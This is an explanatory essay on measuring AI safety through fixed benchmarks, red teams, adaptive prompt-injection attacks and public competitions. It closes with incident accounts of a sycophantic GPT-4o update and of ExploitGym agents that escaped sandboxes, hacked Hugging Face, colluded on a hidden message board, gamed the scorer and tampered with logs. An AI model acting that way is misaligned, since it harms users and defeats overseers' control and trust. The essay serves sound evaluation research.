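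Ordinary use creates the same problem without an attacker, because millions of users give the model many chances to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that scale from a small test. They estimated each query's chance of failing, which may be tiny but not zero, rather than recording only whether it failed. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of every query's chance of passing. Most of the risk often comes from a few bad queries, so they measured how the highest chances of failing grew as they added queries, and extended the trend.

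When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for something so rare, but a factor of ten is a large error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. When the method was used to forecast the single worst query, its forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The researchers assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. They also mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful text, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken much more computation. The method extracts more information from a fixed set, but it can't predict a kind of attack the set doesn't contain.

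### What a red team's numbers mean

Suppose a red team makes 400 attempts to get the email assistant to misbehave, and 30 succeed. That 7.5 percent success rate doesn't show how often users' requests go wrong, because the testers chose inputs they thought would make the assistant misbehave, and when one did, they tried more like it.

To turn a finding into a failure rate, developers need to know how often users send that kind of input. Suppose they collect long quarrels between colleagues and find that the assistant, when asked for a summary, drafts a reply in the angrier colleague's voice 40 percent of the time. If one summary request in 2,000 involves such a quarrel, the failure affects about one summary request in 5,000. Attacks have no stable frequency to use in this calculation, because attackers will send more of whatever works.

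An attack success rate can be hard to interpret even as a measure of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and the prompts and grader measure it properly. The rates based on 392 tries and one try did not measure the same thing.

Some test prompts don't ask for anything harmful. One study used 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, and reported that attacks succeeded especially often on political topics. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political prompts and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. In another category, the study counted a model's tips on using adult dating apps as a successful attack, although the model was being helpful.

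A grader can distort success rates even when it seems equally accurate on two models. In an example from the same paper, attacks actually succeed half the time on each model, and the grader judges 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 76 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of safe ones, so it reports a success rate of 46 percent. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so it reports 60 percent. The second model looks worse, though only the grader's mistakes differ.

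The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64 and 36 percent. They recommend checking the grader separately on each model and each kind of attack, which studies rarely do. They don't object to red teaming meant only to find examples, because a single real example is useful whatever the success rate.

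### Estimating what a red team hasn't found

A red team's records may contain a better clue about the failures it hasn't found. Suppose the 30 failures of the email assistant fall into 11 kinds, five seen repeatedly (24 times in all) and six seen once each. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. Here it is 6/400, or 1.5 percent, so the team can expect a new kind of failure about every 67 attempts. If the team had seen every kind many times, it would have more reason to think it had found most of the kinds this sort of testing can find.

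The reasoning comes from ecology. If half the birds someone sees in a forest belong to species she has seen only once, she has probably missed many species. Böhme applied this to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds randomly altered inputs to other software to try to make it crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, a fuzzer had not crashed a widely used image program, but 447 of the inputs had each sent the program down a path that no other input had taken. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. A new kind of crash would involve a new path, so this was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal one. Twelve hours later, the estimate had fallen to about one in 1.3 million.

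A red team that has found no failures can apply this idea by sorting all the assistant's behaviour into kinds, harmless or not, and counting the kinds it has seen only once. Any failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the estimate gives a rough ceiling on the chance of finding a failure. Counting only failures would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic.

However, the estimate is unreliable for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical limit on how far it can be from the true value. For 400 attempts, the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 26 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to be useful when the estimate is 1.5 percent. The error is usually much smaller than this worst-case limit, but lowering the limit to one point would take about 260,000 attempts.

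The guarantee also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the same source, but red teamers' attempts aren't. When a tester follows up on the angry draft, a kind of failure seen once becomes one seen nine times, and the estimate falls even though she has explored nothing new. If she then turns to calendar invitations, which nobody has tested, new failures may appear much faster than predicted. The fuzzer Böhme used also adapts to its results, and his estimates still became more accurate as the runs got longer. But those runs used millions of inputs, and he warns that the estimates cover only what the fuzzer can generate.

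The testers also have to decide what counts as a kind of failure. If they treat an angry draft to a manager and one to a colleague as different kinds, they will have more kinds seen only once and a higher estimate. A team using the method should probably fix its categories early and count each line of enquiry once, leaving out the follow-ups. Even then, the estimate only covers what this team would find if it carried on in the same way, and a team that knew Turkish or had studied fraud might find other failures on its first afternoon.

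### Not broken in 200 hours

Suppose penetration testers spend 200 hours trying to get the dummy files out of the email assistant, and fail. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation, because the testers stopped before the event they were waiting for. Similarly, if a test of light bulbs ends while one is still burning, we know only that the bulb lasts longer than the test.

If the chance of breaking in is the same in every hour, the rule of three works for hours too. After 200 hours without a break-in, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/200 break-ins per hour, or one every 67 hours on average. A protection that lasts 67 hours on average has about a 5 percent chance of surviving a 200-hour test.

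Now suppose that real attackers are just as skilled but have ten times as long.

| Average time needed to break in | Chance that testers succeed in 200 hours | Chance that attackers succeed in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 hours | 18% | 86% |
| 5,000 hours | 4% | 33% |
| 20,000 hours | 1% | 10% |

In the second row, the testers will probably find nothing and the attackers will probably get in. A developer who has seen only the clean result can't tell which row applies, although the first is unlikely.

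The constant chance per hour is a simplifying assumption that may be wrong in either direction. Testers might try their best ideas in the first week and then get stuck, so ten times the hours would help an attacker less than the table suggests. Or they might spend most of the 200 hours learning how the assistant handles email and be close to success when the money runs out.

Counting people can be more sensible than counting hours. In the first bounty for the prototype of Anthropic's filters, none of the 183 active participants beat them. If the participants worked independently, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6 percent on the chance that another such person would succeed. At that rate, a second group of 339 similar people would include five or six who beat the same filters.

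The result also depends on the conditions of the test. The testers might have had only email access, while an attacker might share a folder with the user. The agreement might have put the mail provider's servers off limits, which wouldn't stop an attacker from targeting them. A report of "not broken in 200 hours" should therefore state the testers' access, scope and experience, and which build they tested.

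### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

In a July 2026 paper, Kaur of APIsec Research Labs puts all these results on a single scale. Kaur thinks critics of AI safety testing have gone too far in calling benchmarks almost worthless. To work out how much a result should change someone's belief that a model is unsafe, Kaur compares how likely the result would be if the model were unsafe with how likely it would be if the model were acceptable.

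Suppose a model is equally likely to have an unsafe failure rate of 1 percent or an acceptable one of 0.5 percent. If it passes all 520 prompts in a test, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 50 to about 7 percent. But if the unsafe rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 percent, the same result lowers the probability only to 44 percent, because a model with either rate would probably pass.

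Kaur uses this to work out how large a test needs to be. For example, a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and who starts from even odds, would need 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 percent, but more than 92,000 if it is 0.01 percent. The eight public test sets in the paper have at most 2,100 prompts each, so they are useful for finding common failures but far too small for rare ones.

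The paper's most striking claim is less convincing. Kaur says that when failures are fairly common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1 percent for an unsafe model and 0.5 percent for an acceptable one, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But in this example, one failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable. A model with a 1 percent failure rate should have failed about five times, so a single failure lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 13 percent. Kaur mentions this in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives the impression that good news outweighs bad news. With 520 prompts, it does so only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

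The comparison concerns how often a model fails, so it does not weaken the basic asymmetry. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure shows the model can fail in that way. If the email assistant must never send private files to a stranger, one reproduced leak shows that it does not meet that requirement, however many cases come back clean.

Kaur also claims that for sufficiently rare failures, no test of feasible size can provide much reassurance. In the main example, the limit is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts. Kaur gets this figure by assuming that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, which is a guess about budgets. Perez and colleagues had a program write half a million questions in 2022, though many were probably too similar to count as independent. The general claim still holds with a larger budget, because a failure that is ten times rarer needs a test about ten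 times as large.

The paper also applies this argument to red teams and penetration tests. Suppose a team would break an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails, the probability that the system is unsafe falls from 50 to 10 percent, which is as much as thousands of fixed prompts might achieve for a rare failure. But if the team would also break an acceptable system 85 percent of the time, its failure lowers the probability only to 40 percent. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a team's clean results informative unless the team succeeds less often against acceptable systems.

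These percentages are invented for illustration, and Kaur admits that the real ones are hard to estimate. A developer can estimate the first by giving testers a system with a known weakness, called a *positive control*. The email assistant's developer could give them an old build that leaked files, without saying which build it is. If they miss the known leak, finding nothing in the new build should not be very reassuring. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often testers succeed against them. The second percentage is harder to estimate because the developer would need a system that it already knew to be acceptable.

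A control can also make a test look better than it is. If the new model recognises that it is being tested and behaves unusually well, the testers' success against the old model will make their failure against the new one seem to mean more than it does.

Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a red-team campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages aren't independent. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first person learned. By this standard, the 200-hour penetration test is one trial if the testers worked as one team.

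Even with a fixed set, the unit being counted can be unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so readers can't work out how often a user would get a bad answer. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one harmful-output rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

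## Experiments and competitions that compare fixed attacks with live attackers

Several groups have tested the same AI models with fixed attacks and with attackers who could adapt. The adaptive attacks usually succeeded much more often. But most of these studies gave the two kinds of attack different numbers of tries, different tasks or different amounts of human help, so the gap doesn't come from adaptation alone.

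### The US and UK experiment

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an experiment that CAISI ran with the UK's AISI. The testers used AgentDojo, a free suite from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel booking service and a bank. In each scenario, an AI agent comes across a prompt injection while carrying out an ordinary request from its user.

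Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the guide to a version of the suite in a UK government collection of tests, lists 40 user requests and 14 malicious goals for the workspace. For example, the user might ask who else is invited to a networking event, while an attacker hides an instruction for the agent to delete a file. A program then checks whether the file is gone. This is safer than using a language model as the judge, because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

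CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the suite and adding more serious goals, such as running a program from an untrusted website or sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. They tested an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which was at the time among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

Red teamers from both institutes wrote new attacks against this model using a random sample of the workspace requests, then tested the attacks on requests they had held back. The strongest old attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 percent.

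The new attacks worked on the held-back requests, so their success wasn't just a result of the red teamers tuning them on the same requests used for scoring. The attacks also worked in the chat, travel and banking settings, which the red teamers hadn't used while writing them. A real attacker may therefore not need to know exactly what the user will ask.

The red teamers adapted their attacks only while writing them. In the final comparison, the old and new attacks were both fixed texts, so the 81 percent is also a fixed-set result, but from attacks aimed at this model. A fixed set can apparently give a fair idea of a model's exposure while the attacks in it are new, but it becomes less informative as models learn to resist them.

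The experiment covers only one model, and CAISI doesn't report how long the red teamers worked, so the result can't be used to estimate the effort required. The institutes also kept the new attacks private, so anyone who runs the public suite still uses an older attack. On the suite's leaderboard, that attack succeeded 7.31 percent of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model than the one in the experiment. Readers can't tell from that figure whether a new attack would succeed 10 percent of the time or 80 percent.

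### Why 25 tries raised the rate only to 80 percent

CAISI also measured what an attacker gains by repeating an attack. It tested attacks with five malicious goals, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to running a ransom scheme in which the agent sends out the user's largest files and then deletes them. On a single try, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as a success if any try worked, the average rose to 80 percent.

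The rise is smaller than it would be if every attack had a 57 percent chance of success on each independent try. The chance of 25 failures in a row would then be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, so the average success rate would have been almost exactly 100 percent.

The attack must therefore have been much less likely to work in some cases than in others. For example, if it never works in a fifth of cases and works 71 percent of the time in the rest, the average success rate on the first try is 0.8 × 0.71, or 57 percent. After 25 tries, it has worked at least once in nearly all of the vulnerable cases and in none of the others, which gives 80 percent. Other mixtures would also fit the results, but they all need a group of cases in which the attack almost never works.

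CAISI's results varied widely by goal. For some goals, attacks succeeded well above the average rate, including the one in which the agent downloads and runs a malicious program. The rate for stealing large amounts of data was low, though CAISI warns against ignoring it because the damage would be so much greater. The developers of the email assistant would have the same problem with an average, because a rate that also covers harmless emails wouldn't show whether forwarding private files is one of the goals that attackers find hard to achieve.

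### CART: adaptive testing against replay

A more recent comparison, Microsoft Research's *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026), used programs in place of human attackers. It tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6.

In the static arm, a program sent stored prompts to the target unchanged. In the adaptive arm, an attacker model (Claude Opus 4.8) wrote each new test after seeing earlier results, often starting from one of the stored prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded both arms by the same rules. The attacker and the grader were also among the seven targets.

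The adaptive program has to decide which of 12 risk categories to test next. It first tries each category, then often uses *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for dividing effort between promising options and uncertain ones. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and picks the category with the highest draw. After six failures in ten tests, the draws average 58 percent. After no failures in ten, they average 8 percent. A category with no tests yet can draw anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the program still checks places it knows little about. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing and the thirteenth found a problem. After the first 12, the program spent 58 of its remaining 87 tests on the two weakest categories.

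Adaptive testing produced a higher failure rate than replay for every model in each of three prompt families. On the harmful requests, GLM-5.2's failure rate was 15.07 percentage points higher under adaptive testing. The gap was widest for agents with simulated tools, where replay found almost no failures and adaptive testing found many in every model.

The arms did not have equal numbers of attempts.

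| Family of prompts | Stored prompts available to replay | Adaptive tests per run |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks and risks, mostly from two public catalogues | 76 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests from three benchmarks | 760 | 1,000 |
| Tasks for agents with tools | 3,254 | 3,200 |

The unequal number of tests matters less than it seems, because the study compares failures per test rather than total failures. Sending 76 prompts another dozen times wouldn't raise the failure rate much. But the adaptive program benefits from a long run, since it can use a larger share of its tests on weaknesses it has already found. Only the agent tasks had roughly equal numbers of tests available.

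The two arms also tested for somewhat different things, which explains some of the gap between their results. The stored harmful requests mostly test whether a model will help someone do harm. When the adaptive program started from them, it found high failure rates for hallucination, needless refusals and false or improper claims about the model's own identity, but the rate for jailbreaks was among the lowest. Adaptive testing did not make every score worse, since on the harmful requests Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 had lower risk scores for following instructions than they did under replay.

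Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They do not report confidence intervals or sample sizes for each comparison, and they say that a confirmatory study should fix its budgets in advance. They also warn that their rates describe what the program found, not how often the models fail in use.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that the failure rate depends heavily on which model attacks. The researchers kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried each of the seven models as attacker and as grader, in all 49 combinations. With Claude as attacker and Gemini as grader, as in the main study, the failure rate was 9.7 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for replay. With GPT-5.5 as attacker and the same grader, the rate was 77 percent. Averaged over all graders, the target failed in 58 percent of tests with GPT-5.5 as attacker and 13 percent with Gemini.

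The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9 percent of the variation among the 49 results and the choice of grader for 5.6 percent. The rest depended on the particular pairing of attacker and grader. To check the grading, six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from one run and agreed with 98.9 percent of them. This is some evidence that the grading was sound, but the reviewers were all language models and could see the original verdicts.

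### Other comparisons, and some exceptions

Defences that look sound against static attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The success rates were above 90 percent for most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

The gap persists on newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven agents on 1,024 tasks with prompt injections. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of the tasks. A program then revised each injection for up to 64 attempts, stopping if the injection succeeded. The success rate rose to 30.66 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23 percent for GPT-5.5, and 78.81 to 95.41 percent for the other five.

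These figures combine the effect of adapting with the effect of trying again, because the original injections get one attempt each and the revised attacks get up to 64. Running each original injection 64 times would separate the two effects, though repetition is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.49 percent to 65 percent.

The choice of cases can also exaggerate the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the defences that did best against static attacks let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. But the researchers measured the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 chosen because they were vulnerable. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. The result is good evidence that the defences can fail, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

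Sometimes an adaptive attack does worse than a fixed one. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that writes new prompt injections to test defences. Against several defences, it succeeded less often than a standard static attack. In most of these cases the defence was weak, so a blunt command already worked well and the program's subtler ones worked slightly less often. The program also couldn't fall back on the static attack, whereas a real attacker could use whichever worked better.

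An adaptive attack that fails can also reveal little about the target. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with a program that learns from its successes, but in most set-ups the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that a failed search is not evidence of robustness, and claims only that the defence resists static attacks.

### Two public competitions

People can find attacks that such programs miss, and a competition lets hundreds of people try. Two large contests took place on the testing company Gray Swan's platform, with support from AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which ran for a month in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, the Indirect Prompt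 Injection Arena, whose results appeared in March 2026.

| | 2025 agent competition | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| How people attacked | By chatting with the agent or by hiding instructions in data it read | Only by hiding instructions in data |
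| What counted as success | The agent broke a rule it was supposed to follow | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user |

Every model in both contests failed at least once. In the Arena, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but against Opus in only 13.

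The two contests' success rates aren't comparable. The 2025 report divides successes by user sessions, which gives 12.7 percent overall and 27.1 percent for hidden instructions. Dividing by attempts instead gives roughly 3.4 percent, close to the Arena's 3.2 percent, but the Arena had newer models and a stricter standard of success, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Successful attacks in the Arena kept rising roughly in line with attempts for all 13 models. The curves would have flattened if participants had been running out of successful attacks. The total of 8,648 therefore reflects how long the contest lasted, and a second contest of the same length might have added about as many again. These successes don't necessarily represent thousands of different flaws, because the organisers removed exact duplicates but still counted reworded versions of the same idea.

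Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant had made 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The rates for several models rose faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it.

### What the Arena's rates leave out

The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, and anyone could switch between models and scenarios at will. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so reputations probably had little influence on which models people attacked. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear connection with the success rate. This makes the large differences between models fairly credible. It also helps answer the suspicion that the contest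 favoured Anthropic, which proposed it and whose models came out best.

The contest gave attackers other advantages. They could see the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outsider who emails the assistant normally doesn't know what the user has asked or which tools the assistant has. The organisers also asked companies to turn off their outer filters, so the results apply to the models and not to the products people use.

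For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. That seems wrong for a skilled attacker, because a rate of 0.5 percent is an average that includes beginners' clumsy attempts. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Against Opus, a typical attempt in the contest had about a 1 in 200 chance of success, while someone who already had a working attack had about a 1 in 2 chance, which is the more relevant figure once an attack has spread.

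Participants saw the agent's response and then chose whether to submit the attack for grading. The rate could therefore also be too low, because a success they overlooked counted as a failure.

### How a contest becomes a benchmark

Both groups of organisers made fixed sets from the attacks in their contests. For the 2025 set, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter grader, then chose at most five for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 4,700 attacks. For the 2026 set, the organisers chose at most nine for each combination, which gave 2,679.

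Zou and colleagues report that their benchmark achieves attack success rates near 100 percent on all the agents they tested. The benchmark contains only attacks that succeeded in the contest, where about 97 percent of attempts failed, so these rates do not mean that almost any attack on an AI agent works.

The score also rises with the number of attacks tried per scenario, because it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works. The fuller version of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models failed in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios after one attack. After ten attacks, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. If each attack independently has a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 percent.

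The 2026 benchmark's scores are much lower because its organisers report the share of individual attacks that work. That share ranges from 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The difference between 53 percent and near 100 percent is very weak evidence of which contest's attacks were stronger.

An attack success rate near 100 percent is unlikely to last, because developers can train new models to resist known attacks. The rate then falls whether or not the models have become harder to attack in general. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well against AgentDojo's old attacks but worse against new ones written for it.

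Zou and colleagues planned to release their test cases and keep a private leaderboard, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to the known attacks and partly to prevent misuse. The Arena's organisers withheld more: they published the simulated environments, so that others can try their own attacks, but only 95 attack texts. Each developer that took part received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. Outsiders can ask for a test against the full set. The organisers hope to hold new contests every quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

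This arrangement is sensible, since thousands of working attacks would be useful to criminals. But outsiders have to trust the organisers' results, and a developer that trains on the attacks it received will probably do better on the same benchmark next time. The regular renewal protects the benchmark from this, as long as the contests continue.

The 95 public attacks are a poor test of most commercial products. The organisers chose attacks that worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model they tried, so anyone who runs the public set on one of those closed models should expect a nearly perfect score.

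Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker called Shade, partly on techniques from its contests. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers hired Gray Swan to run Shade against the model before release, with up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Shade can adapt its attacks to the target, which makes them harder to train against than a fixed list. But the result depends on Shade's skill as well as Beam's resistance, and it isn't comparable with Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which covered 15 attempts.

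### Which attacks transfer to other models

An attack *transfers* if it also works on a model other than the one it was written for. Dziemian and colleagues tested for transfer by running all the benchmark attacks they could on 15 models, including two that weren't in the contest. The 44 attacks from the contest's set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

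The 2025 contest had a similar pattern, and models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes the one-way transfer. The organisers suspect that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions. Part of the explanation may simply be that an attack that has beaten a resistant model has passed a much harder test. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on other models, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

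Attacks that work on one model may not work on another, so it matters which models a test set's attacks were developed against. The 2026 benchmark has 344 attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that succeeded against Opus, because Gemini failed much more often. A resistant model therefore faces mostly attacks that only had to fool weaker models. If the developers of the email assistant use Opus and get a score of 2.5 percent, they have learned mainly that old attacks on other companies' models seldom work on Opus.

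The origin of the attacks also complicates comparisons between old and new models. On the 2026 benchmark, attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, but 344 of the attacks were written specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro. That can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 344 worked on the older model, about 37 percent of the others must have worked too. Gemini 3 Pro seems to resist these attacks better, but nobody in the contest had attacked it directly, and the US and UK experiment shows how much direct attacks can change a score.

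### When the two kinds of test rank models differently

Static and live tests often rank models' resistance in roughly the same order, but the rankings can differ. Attacks succeeded least often against the Claude models, both in the Arena contest and when the organisers replayed a fixed benchmark made from the contest's attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the least resistant model in the contest, but it did better than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier in the replay.

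The results in *BrowseSafe++* are further apart. The original injections fooled GPT-5.5 on 5 of the 1,024 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on 21, so GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe. After the program revised the attacks, it succeeded on 668 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 314 against Sonnet 5. When a model has learned to resist nearly every attack in a set, the few that still work may be a bad guide to how it handles new ones.

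A live test doesn't give a final ranking either. In the CART study, replacing one attacker model with another raised one target's average failure rate from 13 to 58 percent. With a different attacker, Sonnet 5 might be the easier target. Contests have the same weakness, because a few skilled people who know one family of models well can make that family look worse. CAISI values contests mainly for showing what dedicated attackers can find in models that already resist known static attacks, and it plans to use the Arena's data to improve its own tests.

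Success rates also depend on the kind of harm an attack is meant to cause. Some of the attacks in *BrowseSafe++* aim only to change what the agent says, while others aim to change something in the application it is using. The revised attacks of the first kind succeeded 40.57 percent of the time on Sonnet 5 and 81.43 percent on GPT-5.5. For the second kind, the rates were 7.90 and 28.52 percent. In the case of the email assistant, a misleading summary is the first kind of harm and forwarding a private folder is the second. A developer choosing a model for the assistant, and worried mostly about the folder, would compare the second pair of rates and favor Sonnet 5, whereas the static test would have favored GPT-5.5.

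## Failures that got past testing, and which test could have caught them

Unlike researchers running an experiment, developers preparing a release often don't know which failure they are looking for. The failures they miss are also evidence about their tests, but it is weaker than evidence from experiments, because most of it comes from the organisations whose tests fell short and nobody can rerun events with a better test. It is also easy to judge these organisations unfairly, because once people know how a model failed, the test that would have caught it looks obvious, even though it was one of a great many possible tests beforehand.

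### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger.

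OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the tests had shown. Results on the fixed sets, which covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. In an *A/B test*, which compares builds on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.

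Some of the in-house experts who chat with each build before launch said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and some of OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against good numbers and decided to launch the model.

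By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when its metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some builds early.

The A/B test may have been misleading. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes those ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so if people reward flattery, the training would have encouraged it and the test would have given it high scores. This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

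A penetration test would not have helped, because nobody was attacking anything. A fixed-set evaluation could probably have caught the problem, and sycophancy was an obvious thing to test for, since OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged it. Red teaming could have caught it too. The experts who chatted with the model were already doing a loose form of red teaming, and they had noticed that something seemed off. They could have followed up by describing a bad plan to the model, then a worse one, and comparing its replies with the old build's.

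However, OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about every update, their unease about this one was a poor warning, and acting on such unease every time would have held back good updates.

### The agents that left ExploitGym

In the summer of 2026, several tests themselves caused harm. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a fixed set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to know what they could do. In July, some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens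 of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a shared message board that they weren't supposed to have. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, writes that the agents had a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They also tried to tamper with the logs.

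The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the flag. Most of them already had the right flag but believed the scorer would check this too. The scorer would have counted a stolen flag as a success, so nobody could have discovered the break-in from the scores.

The tasks were also part of the problem. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI thinks the agents kept trying riskier things partly because they rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. An impossible task may give a capable agent a reason to look for answers elsewhere, whereas a broken question in a maths benchmark only distorts the score.

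OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but doesn't explain how. The agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service the sandboxes used to install software. That service had its own internet connection.

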